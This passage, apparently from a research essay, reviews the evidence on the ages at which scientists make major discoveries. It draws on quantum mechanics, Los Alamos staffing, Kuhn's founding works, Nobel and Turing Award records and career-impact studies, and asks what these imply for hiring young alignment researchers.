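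The older men were also less attached to the old theory than one might expect. Sommerfeld had done more than anyone to elaborate the orbits, yet in 1924, at 55, he gave them up in his treatment of complex spectra, and Pauli wrote to congratulate him. Born, at 41, was also sceptical of orbits and wanted a theory that used only observable quantities. Bohr went much further and was willing to give up strict conservation of energy. Early in 1924, he, Kramers, then 29, and John Slater, an American visitor aged 23, proposed a theory in which energy was conserved only on average and not in each atomic event. Experiments by Walter Bothe and Hans Geiger soon showed that it was wrong.

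Still, the young Heisenberg succeeded where the older Born had tried and failed. Born had the same aim and knew more mathematics, and he had spent months with Jordan looking for the right translation from classical to quantum quantities. In July 1925, he wrote to Einstein that he felt very unsure of himself, and he wondered how anyone could keep up with Jordan and Heisenberg. The comparison supports the case for youth only weakly, because Pauli was also young and had sketched much the same programme in a letter to Bohr in December 1924 without carrying it out.

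Schrödinger, who was 38 and worked in Zurich, outside the three schools, started from de Broglie's waves and reached an equally successful theory half a year after Heisenberg. He fits Kuhn's description better as a newcomer to the field than as a young scientist, since he was an experienced physicist but had written comparatively little on atomic structure.

Quantum mechanics was a revolution in Kuhn's sense. By the early 1920s, most atomic physicists accepted Bohr's atom, worked on the same spectra and agreed that a good theory would predict them, but they lacked rules that worked. A brilliant student could therefore learn in three or four years exactly where the theory failed, and when a better one arrived, its success with hydrogen was obvious to everyone in the field. A preparadigmatic field offers neither advantage, because its researchers haven't agreed on a theory or on what a good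 one should predict.

### The average age at Los Alamos

The second favourite example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and in particular its design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. A typical version of the claim appears in *National Lab Briefs*, a news item published in The Scientist about 45 years after the laboratory opened. It refers to "boy wonder scientists" with an average age of only 29, but gives no source.

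*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of the Los Alamos laboratory, includes a graph of the ages of civilian staff in May 1945, based on the personnel office's card file. The average age was 29.4 for scientific employees and 31.3 for the others, and the most common age in both groups was 27. Only one man among the scientific employees was over 58.

David Hawkins wrote the volume with the graph in 1946. The Nuclear Museum records that he was a philosopher who came to Los Alamos in 1943 as an aide to the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and then became the project's historian. He included the graph to explain why the laboratory had to work hard to keep its scientists, most of whom were young enough to be drafted. The history prints curves and averages but not individual ages, so readers cannot recalculate the figure or break it down by type of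 work.

The graph covers only civilians, who made up just half of the laboratory's 2,231 staff by May 1945. There were 1,109 civilians, 1,055 enlisted men in the army's Special Engineer Detachment, and 67 others, presumably from the Women's Army Corps. About 29 per cent of the enlisted men, or roughly 300, had college degrees, and a few had doctorates. The 29.4 figure therefore excludes people like Val Fitch, an enlisted technician who was 22 when the war ended and later won a Nobel Prize. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, he worked in a very small group under the British physicist Ernest Titterton.

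The average is probably too high because the graph leaves out enlisted men, who included some of the laboratory's youngest scientists. In February 1944, the War Department stopped exempting men under 22 from the draft. Hawkins and colleagues report that the laboratory had a small, highly trained group of that age and could keep them only by having the army draft them and send them back in uniform.

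So the famous figure is real, and the technical staff as a whole may have been even younger. This was largely because of the war. Experienced scientists were scarce because other military projects had already recruited many of them. The working population at Los Alamos doubled about every nine months, and the laboratory needed only a few senior scientists but many junior ones. Diven was a graduate student at Berkeley who planned to join the navy until Oppenheimer persuaded him to come to Los Alamos instead (Diven 1983). We can't tell from this history whether an older staff would have done worse.

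### Who led the work

An average also doesn't show who made the decisions. The following table gives the ages of some leaders and junior staff on 16 July 1945, the day of the first nuclear test. Most of the positions listed come from the American Institute of Physics' *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*.

| Person | Age | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Compton | 52 | Director of the Chicago project, which developed reactors |
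| Leslie Groves | 48 | General in charge of the whole Manhattan Project |
| George Kistiakowsky | 44 | Head of the Explosives Division |
| Enrico Fermi | 43 | Associate director and head of F Division |
| William Parsons | 43 | Associate director and head of the Ordnance Division |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | 41 | Director of Los Alamos |
| Hans Bethe | 39 | Head of the Theoretical Division |
| Robert Bacher | 39 | Head of the Weapon Physics Division |
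| Robert Wilson | 31 | Head of the Research Division |
| Joseph Kennedy | 29 | Head of the Chemistry and Metallurgy Division |
| Richard Feynman | 27 | Leader of a group in the Theoretical Division |
| Val Fitch | 22 | Enlisted technician |

The heads of the seven scientific and technical divisions at Los Alamos were 38 on average, about nine years older than the average civilian scientist there. They were young for such responsibilities, especially Kennedy and Wilson. But most had been doing research for a decade or more, far longer than the young scientists who worked under them, and Fermi already had a Nobel Prize.

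Los Alamos also had older visitors, including Niels Bohr, who was 58 when he first came in December 1943. Hawkins and colleagues write that the physicists had become so absorbed in small problems of production that they had neglected some basic questions, including the fission process itself. They therefore could not reliably predict how often neutrons of different energies would split a nucleus rather than simply be captured by it. Bohr's interest led to new theory and experiments that answered many of these questions. He also helped design the initiator, the device that supplied neutrons to start the chain reaction.

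The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor, who was in his late fifties, helped with a different problem. The laboratory planned to detonate a plutonium bomb by implosion, using explosives to squeeze the metal inwards. This required an understanding of how materials flow, but the staff were mostly nuclear physicists with no experience of the subject, and their work was too formal and mathematical. Apart from the mathematician John von Neumann's contributions, most of the simple physical understanding came from discussions with Taylor. He showed them, for example, that the boundary between a light material and a heavy one is unstable when the light one pushes the heavy one, which affected the design of both the initiator and the bomb.

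Bohr and Taylor are the best evidence for research taste in any of these cases. Bohr could tell which questions his former students had wrongly stopped asking, and Taylor knew which simple considerations mattered in a subject that was new to everyone else. Insiders who admired both men wrote the history, but its account of their contributions is specific. In *Looks can be deceiving* (Gibson, 2022), the laboratory's historian Alan Carr similarly attributes the outsized contribution of its many foreign-born scientists to their being "very experienced in their fields". He also includes a variety of age groups in the diversity he thinks the project needed.

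### A known science and an unknown design

The basic discoveries behind the bomb came before Los Alamos and did not come mainly from young scientists. Otto Hahn was 59 when he and Fritz Strassmann, 36, found the chemical evidence for fission in 1938. Lise Meitner, 60, and her nephew Otto Frisch, 34, explained it. When Oppenheimer gathered theorists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, they found no large gaps in their understanding of how a bomb would work. In December, Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The February 1943 letter setting out Oppenheimer's duties described the laboratory's purpose as the development and manufacture of "an instrument of war".

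Hawkins insists that building the bomb was not ordinary engineering, because it required research in an area that scientists had explored only in outline. The laboratory originally planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. By the summer of 1944, measurements had shown that plutonium gave off too many neutrons of its own for this to work, and Oppenheimer had to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. Kistiakowsky, an expert on explosives, took over the implosion experiments from the physicist Seth Neddermeyer, who was seven years younger.

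But these were puzzles within a mature science. The staff agreed on the nuclear physics and what would count as success, and they could measure most of what they did not know. More than half eventually worked in the workshops or in divisions for weapon design, explosives and ordnance, while the theoretical and research divisions stayed small. In such a setting, a senior scientist can divide a large problem into parts and give one to a 25-year-old, who will know when it is solved.

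Los Alamos is therefore good evidence that people in their twenties can do difficult technical work quickly when experienced leaders choose the problems. It does little to support the claim that they do best in a field without a paradigm. It would be more relevant to alignment if alignment's main problems were already well defined, but then the usual reason for preferring young researchers would no longer apply.

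### The founders on Kuhn's list

Kuhn's own examples are more relevant to the question. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he named seven works that for a time defined the legitimate problems and methods of a field. Two are ancient, Aristotle's *Physics* and Ptolemy's *Almagest*, and nobody knows exactly how old either man was at the time of writing. Four people wrote the other five. The starting dates in the table are approximate because it is often unclear when work began.

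| Work | Published | Author's age | Work began | Author's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Newton, *Principia* | 1687 | 44 | 1684 | 41 |
| Isaac Newton, *Opticks* | 1704 | 61 | 1666 | 23 |
| Benjamin Franklin, *Experiments and Observations on Electricity* | 1751 | 45 | 1746 | 40 |
| Antoine Lavoisier, *Elementary Treatise of Chemistry* | 1789 | 45 | 1772 | 29 |
| Charles Lyell, *Principles of Geology* (first volume) | 1830 | 32 | 1827 | 29 |

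The authors were 45 on average at publication, but when they began, their average age was 32 and their median age was 29. Founders can therefore look middle-aged or young, depending on which ages someone cites.

The second set is the better guide to when people have new ideas, because these books came out after years of work and the timing had little to do with creativity. Newton held back the *Opticks* until his old critic Robert Hooke had died. But starting dates are also more open to interpretation. The table dates the start of the *Principia* to 1684, when a visit from the astronomer Edmond Halley prompted Newton to write it. Newton later said that he had begun to think about gravity and the moon's orbit in the 1660s. Using the earlier date lowers the average starting age from 32 to 29.

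Lavoisier was 29 when he began the experiments on combustion that led to his new chemistry, but he took another 16 years to produce the textbook from which others could learn it. Whether he founded the field at 29 or 45 depends on whether founding means having the first idea or giving other people a framework they can use.

Franklin is the most awkward case for the argument that discovery favors the young. He began studying electricity at about 40, as a successful printer with no scientific training, and published his book on it five years later. Kuhn wrote that the people who invent new paradigms are almost always either very young or very new to their field, and Franklin fits that description only because he was new.

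The list also mixes revolutions with first paradigms. Lavoisier's work was a revolution because it overthrew an existing theory, in which burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. Kuhn presented the *Opticks* and Franklin's book as the first paradigms in their fields, which makes them the closest matches to a field like alignment that has no paradigm yet. Newton began the work behind his book at 23, and Franklin began his at 40.

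So few cases can refute a sweeping claim. Franklin is enough to show that founders need not be young, and Lyell that they need not be old. But they cannot show how much more often the young succeed. Taking Newton's earlier start, three of the four authors began before they were 35. Suppose that half of the people working on such subjects were under 35 and that age made no difference. The chance that at least three of four founders would be under 35 is then

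4 × (1/2)⁴ + (1/2)⁴ = 5/16,

or about 31 per cent. If only 30 per cent of those people were under 35, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, which is suggestive but still not strong evidence. Nobody knows the true percentage for natural philosophers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

Even this calculation treats the four as a random sample of founders, but Kuhn chose them because they illustrated his theory. He also had no reason to include people whose bold ideas failed. In 1924 Bohr, Kramers and Slater, aged 38, 29 and 23, proposed a theory at least as radical as Heisenberg's. It failed, and it rarely appears in arguments about the creativity of the young.

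## Ages at great discoveries: prize records by field and period

To count discoveries by age fairly, researchers have to choose the discoveries before looking up the ages. Harvey Lehman, the psychologist whose data left Kuhn unsatisfied, did this for many fields in *Age and Achievement* (1953). Over (1989) explains in *Age and Scholarly Impact* that Lehman relied on histories of each science to identify outstanding contributions, then found each contributor's age in the year the work first appeared. He then counted the contributions in each age band, typically five years wide.

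In every discipline, people under 40 had made the most contributions. Output rose quickly to a peak, usually in the thirties, and then fell slowly. Lehman found peaks at ages 26 to 30 in chemistry, 30 to 34 in mathematics and physics, and 35 to 39 in geology and astronomy. The curves were similar whichever histories he used. He also applied the method well beyond science. In a report on one of his articles, Time listed billiard champions and male film stars among those who peak in their early thirties. Time also reported that talented men kept up the quantity of their work until about 50, long after its quality peaked.

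Some critics suspected that early deaths explained the decline. Lehman repeated the count for scientists who had lived past 70 and got nearly the same curve.

He had no such answer to the complaint that he ignored how many people of each age were working. Over uses psychology to illustrate the problem. American universities awarded 545 doctorates in the subject in 1930–34 and 11,939 in 1970–74, growth of nearly 8 per cent a year. On the assumptions of the earlier growth table, about 74 per cent of the people in a field growing at that rate are under 40. Historians add to the problem by giving a discipline's early years more space than the number of people then working in it justifies, which favours work that scientists did early in their careers.

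Harriet Zuckerman, the sociologist who helped develop the theory of codification, compared the ages at which American Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work with the ages of American scientists in general, which Lehman had not done. Most of the laureates had been young, but so were most scientists, and the two distributions were similar. She concluded that young scientists were no more likely than older ones to make such discoveries.

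Over used the same reasoning on 539 highly cited articles in psychology journals, pairing each with a rarely cited article from the same journal. By his figures, the first author was less than ten years past the doctorate for 58 per cent of the highly cited articles and 66 per cent of the rarely cited ones. Younger psychologists wrote most of the influential papers because they wrote most of the papers overall. This tests the average article, though, and the rare discoveries that interested Lehman might follow a different pattern.

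### Nobel laureates since 1900

Jones and Weinberg made the most thorough study of those rare discoveries, using historical and biographical sources to establish when each Nobel laureate in science up to 2008 did the prize-winning work. Jones had earlier done much the same for 547 laureates, including economists, starting from the Nobel Foundation's biographies. He could date the work to a single year in 75 per cent of cases. For the others, whose prizes covered several contributions, he used the middle of the period. Using the first or last year instead made almost no difference to the trend.

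Jones and Weinberg's sample of 525 gives these mean ages at the time of the work:

| Field | Laureates | All years | Work up to 1905 | Work from 1985 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 182 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 153 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 190 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

Physics has the lowest average age at discovery over the whole period but the highest since 1985. The largest gap between any two fields over the whole period is 3 years, while the average age rose by more than 7 years in every field. Differences between fields account for about 2.5 per cent of the variation in laureates' ages, and changes over time within fields account for about 12 per cent. At least 85 per cent of the variation is therefore between people who worked in the same field at about the same time, so even the best prediction from field and date would be wrong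 by many years for most laureates.

To follow the changes more closely, Jones and Weinberg estimated the chance that a prize-winning discovery made in year Y came from someone aged 30 or younger, using a curve of the form

Pr(age ≤ 30) = 1/(1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁Y^p + b₂Y^q))).

They tried various powers p and q, kept the pair that fitted best, and then did the same for age 40. The formula produces a smooth curve that can rise and fall, so a peak in a given year is the top of that curve and doesn't mean the year had an unusual number of young winners.

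In physics, the share of prize-winning work done by age 30 was about 20 per cent at the start of the twentieth century, peaked at 31 per cent in 1923, then fell towards zero. The share done by age 40 rose from about 60 per cent before 1905 to a peak of 78 per cent in 1934, then fell to 19 per cent by 2000. In chemistry, the share done by age 40 fell from 66 per cent in 1900 to almost nothing in 2000, without rising first. In medicine, prize-winning work done at very young ages became rarer, but little else changed. Jones and Weinberg found a similar rise and fall in physics when they used sources other than the Nobel Prize, and changes in the age of the population did not explain it.

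This is the best statistical support for the story about young physicists and quantum mechanics, but its timing gives weaker support to the claim that young researchers do better in fields without a paradigm. The peak for age 30 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1905 to 1942. The peak for age 40 came seven years after the theory reached its standard form in 1927, with an interval of 1924 to 1944. Young physicists may have done well because physics lacked a working framework, or because it had just acquired a powerful new one that they could use to solve many problems. The prize data fit both explanations, and only the first would be a reason to expect the same in alignment today.

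### Theory, training and recent papers

Jones and Weinberg looked for features of the work and of the laureates that went with early discovery. They classified each prize by whether the work had an important theoretical component, and recorded the age at which each laureate received the highest degree, nearly always a doctorate. The best-fitting equation was

age at discovery = 31.9 + 0.304 × (age at highest degree) − 4.43 × (1 if theoretical, 0 if not).

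On average, a theorist who finished a doctorate at 25 would make a prize-winning discovery at about 35, and an experimenter who finished at 30 would make one at about 41. A common explanation is that experiments may require deeper knowledge of a field, whereas a theorist can work by reasoning alone. Nintil's *Age and science* takes this explanation from a review chapter by Jones, E. J. Reedy and Weinberg.

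In physics, both predictors followed roughly the same course as the age of discovery. Theoretical work peaked at 46 per cent of prize-winning contributions in 1933. The share of laureates who had a doctorate by age 25 peaked around 1911, though with a very wide margin of error, and fell towards zero by the end of the century.

The match is much better in timing than in size. If physicists finished their doctorates eight years later and theory went from 46 per cent of the prizes to none, the equation would add about 4.5 years, with 2.4 from the later doctorates and 2.0 from the loss of theorists. The actual rise in physics was 13.4 years. The young also gained ground among both theorists and experimenters in early twentieth-century physics, so the change cannot have come only from a switch to theory. Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have found the causes, and they mention the norms, institutions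 and scale of science as other possibilities.

They also estimated how much old knowledge a physicist needed. For each year of the century, they took the 100 most-cited papers in each field and calculated the average age of the works those papers cited. They then compared this with the average for the rest of science and engineering, to remove trends common to all fields. Relative to other fields, the leading physics papers' reliance on older work was lowest in 1935, with a confidence interval of 1930 to 1940.

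An influx of young physicists who had never read the older literature could have produced this pattern. To check, Jones and Weinberg compared each physicist's papers only with that physicist's other papers. The pattern remained, with a peak around 1920, so people already in the field had also turned to newer work. This counts somewhat against the theory that older scientists cling to what they know, and in favour of the view that a revolution leaves everyone with less to learn. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, but this didn't hold back his later work. However, citing recent papers only shows that established physicists read them. They may still have been worse than their students at building on them.

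Jones and Weinberg suggest that falling ages at discovery, more theoretical work and citations to newer papers might mark a scientific revolution. They have one clear example. The idea would be much more convincing if a second field had shown all of these signs during an upheaval, but neither chemistry nor medicine did.

### Inventors, and a later start

Prize committees might have come to favour older people over the century. Jones guarded against this by adding 286 great inventors from two almanacs of technology, which list each year's notable advances. They include Leo Baekeland, who invented an early plastic, Frank Whittle, who developed the jet engine, and Virginia Apgar, who devised the health score for newborn babies. Only 7 per cent of the people in the data were both laureates and great inventors, yet the two groups had nearly the same age distribution.

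In his data, 42 per cent of great achievements came from people in their thirties, 30 per cent from people in their forties and 14 per cent from people over 50. Nobody made one before 19, and only 7 per cent of the achievers were 26 or younger, as Einstein was in 1905.

The average age rose by about six years over the century, or about eight after allowing for changes in the mix of fields and countries. As noted earlier, an ageing population explains some 40 per cent of this. To see where in people's lives the rest came from, Jones used census data on Americans and modelled the average potential for a great achievement at age a as

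x(a) = L₁(a) × L₂(a), where L₁(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a−μ)/ω)).

L₁ is the share of future innovators who have started productive work by age a. Half of them have started by age μ, and ω measures how spread out the starting ages are. L₂ is a similar curve that begins near one and falls later in life.

Jones found that the age at which people started productive work (μ) rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000. They did not make up for the later start by staying productive longer, as L₂ hardly changed. The age of peak productivity rose from about 30 to nearly 40, and the total potential of a career shrank by about 30 per cent.

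These estimates adjust for the number of people alive or working at each age and still show a peak. At least for the oldest and the very young, they conflict with Zuckerman's conclusion that age makes no difference. Stephan and Levin (1993) studied the prizes from 1901 to 1992 in *Age and the Nobel Prize Revisited* and reached a view closer to Jones's. They found that prize-winning work did not require extraordinary youth, but the odds of doing it fell markedly in mid-life and steeply after 50.

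Jones also had some evidence that training caused the later start, because both world wars interrupted people's education regardless of their talent. He looked at laureates who had a first degree but no doctorate when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. They received their doctorates about two years later than other laureates, so the war had postponed their training rather than replaced it. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years later, though the First World War had little such effect. People who lived through either war between the ages of 20 and 25 were much less likely to make a great discovery between 25 and 30, after the war had ended. If only mental quickness mattered, they should have been as likely as anyone else to make one at that age.

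### Wray's case for middle age

The philosopher K. Brad Wray goes further than Zuckerman and gives the advantage to the middle-aged. *Middle-Aged Scientists are Most Potent*, his article for The Scientist, counts people up to 35 as young, 36 to 45 as middle-aged and anyone older as old. Wray accepts that young scientists have made a large share of the significant discoveries. But he estimates that about 45 per cent of scientists working between 1700 and 1960 were under 36, because the number of scientists doubled every 15 years.

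That estimate is reasonable. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and they start at 25, the growth formula implies that about 50 per cent are under 36 if they retire at 60, and 46 per cent if they retire at 70. The middle-aged would make up only 25 to 28 per cent, so they can make more than their share of the discoveries and still make fewer in total than the young.

Wray's examples support his argument less well than his arithmetic does. By his own definition, Galileo, Wilhelm Röntgen and Louis Pasteur were all old when they did the work he cites. Galileo was 52 when he found that falling bodies of different weights drop at the same rate, Röntgen was 50 when he discovered X-rays, and Pasteur did much of his important work on bacteria between 55 and 58.

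His stronger evidence comes from a study of early bacteriology. In *An examination of the contributions of young scientists in new fields*, Wray (2004) asked whether new specialties give young scientists a better chance than established ones do. He examined a series of significant discoveries from the field's first 22 years and found that middle-aged scientists had made a disproportionate number of them. His explanation is that discoverers need equipment, money and colleagues, which they get by working towards the centre of a research community, and this takes time even when the community is new.

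Bacteriology is a closer match for alignment than anything in the Nobel records, because people who enter a field in its first two decades cannot rely on a long tradition within it. The result contradicts the premise that the young do best in such fields. But this is only one field, and a few people dominated it. Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis at 38 and the one that causes cholera at 40, so a count of discoveries gives a lot of weight to his career. It is also hard to say who counted as a bacteriologist, since the field was recruiting from medicine and chemistry. And bacteriologists needed laboratories and patients or animals, so they depended more on a central position in the field than someone who can do useful work with a notebook.

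### The wait for a prize

Reports on laureates' ages often give their age at the award, which can change even if the age at discovery does not. Akst's *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards* describes a comparison by Robert Redelmeier and David Naylor, who found that the medicine laureates of 1983–2015 were 7.6 years older on average than those of 1950–1982. Both groups had done the work at about the same age, but the committee took longer to reward the later group. InsideHook's *Nobel Prizes Are Increasingly Awarded Later in Scientists’ Careers* reports, using figures from the journal Nature, that the wait between publication and prize for the prizes in general was 10 to 15 years in the 1940s and 1950s and is 20 to 30 years in this century.

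*The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) projected that, if the trend continued, the average age of laureates in physics and chemistry would reach average life expectancy by the end of the century. One explanation it considers is that great discoveries are becoming more common. A prize can honour at most two discoveries a year, so committees would have to reach further and further back to avoid passing over deserving ones.

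The wait for a prize is even longer in economics. *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026* (2026) analyses every prize from 1969 onwards and finds that a candidate's chance of winning peaks at 71 or 72. The committee tends to reward one or a few seminal papers rather than a life's work, so most winners did the decisive research decades earlier.

The delay also distorts the recorded ages at discovery, because the Nobel Prize is not awarded posthumously. With a wait of 25 years, someone who makes a discovery at 28 receives the prize at 53, while someone who makes an equally good one at 60 has to live to 85 to receive it. Longer delays should therefore have lowered the recorded ages. Jones and Weinberg found that they rose anyway, which suggests that for most of the century the true rise was at least as large as the recorded one.

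For the most recent work, the bias runs the other way and makes discoverers look older. A discovery made after 1985 appears in Jones and Weinberg's data only if the prize came by 2008. Few older discoverers died before they could receive a prize that quickly, but many young ones were still waiting for theirs in 2008. Jones and Weinberg's average age of 50.3 for recent physics is also uncertain because it is based on few laureates, with a 95 per cent margin of about six years either way.

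Bjørk (2019) gives a lower figure in *The age at which Noble Prize research is conducted*. Chemistry World reports that he studied 61 physics laureates since 1995, 46 chemistry laureates since 2000 and 30 medicine laureates since 2006, and dated their work by the key papers listed in the Nobel Foundation's background documents. According to Nintil, the average age was 44 overall and 42 in physics. Bjørk groups people by the year of the prize, so a physicist who won in 1998 for work done in 1970 counts as recent in his sample but not in Jones and Weinberg's. The typical age for important physics today probably lies between the two figures.

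The date of a discovery is also partly a matter of choice. Stephan and Levin found that their results depended on how they defined it. According to Nintil, Dietrich and Srinivasan (2011) dated discoveries by when laureates had the original insight instead of when they published the key work, and concluded that ideas that overturn a paradigm come overwhelmingly to people in their twenties and early thirties. But they did not separate early laureates from recent ones or allow for discoverers who died before they could win. The founders on Kuhn's list likewise looked young or middle-aged depending on the date chosen.

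These lists contain only winners, so they leave out bold ideas that failed, whatever the scientist's age. Jones and Wray use shares of the workforce to correct for the number of people at each age, but this does not correct for the number of attempts they made.

### Peak ages by field

Nobel Prizes do not cover mathematics or computer science, the two established subjects nearest to much alignment research. The Fields Medal, the main award in mathematics, is no use as evidence about age because it goes only to people of about 40 or younger. That leaves Lehman's band of 30 to 34, but it lacks a base rate. Nintil reports contrary evidence from the sociologist Stephen Cole, who followed a group of mathematicians through their careers and found no correlation between age and either papers or citations.

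Economics may be a useful comparison because much of the work is mathematical theory. *Creative Careers*, a study of Nobel laureates in economics, estimates that many of them peaked creatively well before 30. Such early peaks are hard to reconcile with the usual economic account of careers, in which people slow down because retirement is near and further investment in their skills is no longer worthwhile.

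The table shows the best available figures. They measure different things, so ages in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Field | Age | What the age refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 26–30 | Band with the most contributions in histories | Lehman |
| Mathematics | 30–34 | Same | Lehman |
| Physics | 30–34 | Same | Lehman |
| Geology, astronomy | 35–39 | Same | Lehman |
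| Physics | 37 | Mean at Nobel work, whole period | Jones and Weinberg |
| Chemistry | 40 | Same | Jones and Weinberg |
| Medicine | 40 | Same | Jones and Weinberg |
| Physics, recent prizes | 42 | Mean at Nobel work, prizes since 1995 | Bjørk |
| Science and technology, US | 30 in 1900, nearly 40 in 2000 | Peak after correcting for population | Jones |
| Bacteriology, first 22 years | 36–45 | Group with more than its share of discoveries | Wray |
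| Economics | Under 30 for many | Peak of individual laureates | *Creative Careers* |
| Computer science | 57 | Median at the award, not at the work | *Turing Award elites revisited* |

The computer science figure comes from *Turing Award elites revisited* (2021), which studies winners of the subject's highest prize. It gives only their age at the award, so the work must have come earlier, sometimes by two decades or more. The change over time is more informative than the median. Most winners before 1987 were about 40, but the average was around 57 between 1987 and 2002 and about 70 after 2002. The early winners had been in research for less than 20 years when they received the award, and recent ones for about 40.

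The age of Turing Award winners could have risen even if computer scientists had not become slower to make discoveries. When the award began in 1966, electronic computing was only about two decades old, and most people in it were fairly young. Any prize for alignment research would have young winners at first for the same reason.

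## Output and impact over whole careers

Prize records cannot show whether scientists usually do their best work early, because they include only careers with an exceptional success. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) shows how much this selection matters among Nobel laureates. Their prize-winning papers did not fall at random within their careers, but among their other papers, the most-cited one was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between.

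A fairer test includes ordinary researchers as well as prizewinners, and compares each person's early papers with their later ones. This comparison also avoids the base-rate problem, because it doesn't depend on how many young people a field contains.

### When the most-cited paper comes

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied physicists who published in the Physical Review journals between 1893 and 2010. From 236,884 authors, they kept the 2,887 whose publications spanned at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in its first ten years and identified each physicist's most-cited paper.

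Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first, which looks like the familiar early peak. To test whether their papers were better in that period, the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers and left the publication dates alone. This removed any link between career stage and citations. The top papers in the shuffled careers came at the same times as in the real ones, so the peak reflected how much people published at each stage. Part of the drop after 20 years came from the choice of sample, because some of the careers ended soon after that point.

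The timing of a scientist's most-cited paper shows no pattern when papers are counted by their order of publication instead of by year. Each paper in the sequence is equally likely to be the most cited, a finding called the random-impact rule. For example, Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire.

Suppose a scientist writes 50 papers in 30 years, 30 of them (60 per cent) in the first 15 years. Under the random-impact rule each paper has a 1 in 50 chance of being her most cited, so the chance that it comes from the first half of her career is

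30 × 1/50 = 60 per cent.

Her best paper is one and a half times as likely to come early as late, although she was never any better at research when she was young. If she really had been better, so that each early paper had twice the chance of each late one, the figure would be

(2 × 30)/(2 × 30 + 20) = 75 per cent.

To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many papers she wrote in each half, as well as the date of her best one.

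The rule held in six other disciplines, including economics and biology, and for papers with a single author. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same in other creative work. Stanley Kubrick's biggest film came 30 years after he started, while Michael Jackson had his greatest hit much earlier in his career. The rule also agrees with Simonton's assumption that a creator's rate of success does not improve with practice. The main weakness is that the data provide little information about people who left research after a few papers.

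Random timing does not mean that everyone has the same chance of writing an important paper. Sinatra and colleagues model a paper's citations as

c = Qp,

where p is the potential of the project, which varies from paper to paper in the same way for everyone, and Q is the author's ability to make something of it. In their estimates, the logarithm of p has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of Q has a variance of 0.21. The two are independent, so about 82 per cent of the variation in (log) citations comes from differences between projects and 18 per cent from lasting differences between scientists. Those lasting differences still matter a great deal over a career. The best of 100 papers by someone with a Q of 1.2 can expect about 30 citations, and the best of 100 by someone with a Q of 10 can expect about 250.

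If ability declined with age, Q should fall. The researchers compared Q in the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95 per cent of them, Q changed no more than it would have if their papers had come in random order. But Q is a measure of citations and may partly reflect a scientist's institution or reputation, so an older physicist's fame could hide some decline in their work.

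### Runs of good work

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* that the random-impact rule is compatible with the common observation that scientists have golden periods. They studied 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors. Each of a scientist's three most-cited papers fell at random in the sequence of that scientist's work, but the three tended to fall close together. The top two were 1.57 times as likely to come one after the other as by chance.

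They explain this with a simple model in which citations to a scientist's papers vary around a personal average that rises for a while and then drops back. When they fitted the model to real careers, 90 per cent of scientists had at least one run of papers with a higher average, and 68 per cent of those had only one. Runs typically lasted about 3.7 years and could start anywhere in a scientist's sequence of papers. Scientists published no more papers during a run than at other times, but those papers were better cited.

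A flexible model may fit some runs to pure noise, but the clustering of the top papers does not depend on the model. The clustering could arise because one good idea yields several papers, a possibility that Liu and colleagues also consider. Whichever explanation is right, one scientist's exceptional year at 26 is weak evidence about the effect of being 26, since another scientist's comes at 50. It is also a poor guide to what the 26-year-old will do next, because the run may be nearly over by the time a funder notices three excellent papers in a row.

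### Tenure and the shape of a career

The random-impact rule fails for American academics who gain tenure, a permanent post that universities usually award or refuse after a fixed trial period. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 12,611 of these academics in 15 disciplines, from five years before tenure to five years after. They tended to publish their most-cited paper before tenure. The rule held for several groups outside the tenure system that the researchers also tested.

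Papers in the top 5 per cent for citations also became rarer after tenure, both as a share of output and, in general, in absolute number. Publication rates climbed until about the year before tenure and then levelled off or fell, whether people gained tenure six or 14 years after the doctorate, so the change seems to have more to do with tenure than with age. Tenured academics also took more risks, and about two-thirds started on at least one new topic, so their choice of work may explain some of the lost citations. Much alignment research happens outside universities, where there is no tenure decision to produce an early peak.

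After tenure, output fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, but stayed high in laboratory sciences, where a professor directs a team of students and junior researchers. The pattern held when Tripodi and colleagues counted only the papers on which laboratory scientists were lead authors. Alignment includes both solitary theoretical work and team experiments, so there is no reason to expect output to follow the same curve across the whole field.

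Even within a single field, the average curve describes few people. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, examined 2,453 computer science professors at all 205 North American departments that award doctorates in the subject. On average, output rose for about five years after hiring, fell slowly for another five and then stayed level. To see how many individuals followed the usual story of early growth and slow decline, they took the 1,091 who had been professors for 10 to 25 years and fitted two joined straight lines to each person's yearly output:

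f(t) = b + m₁t up to year t\*, and b + m₁t\* + m₂(t − t\*) afterwards.

Here b is output at the start, m₁ and m₂ are the slopes of the two lines, and t\* is the year when they meet. In the usual story, output rises at first (m₁ > 0), peaks within ten years (t\* < 10) and then falls more slowly than it rose (m₂ < 0 and |m₂| < m₁). Only 20 per cent of the professors met these conditions.

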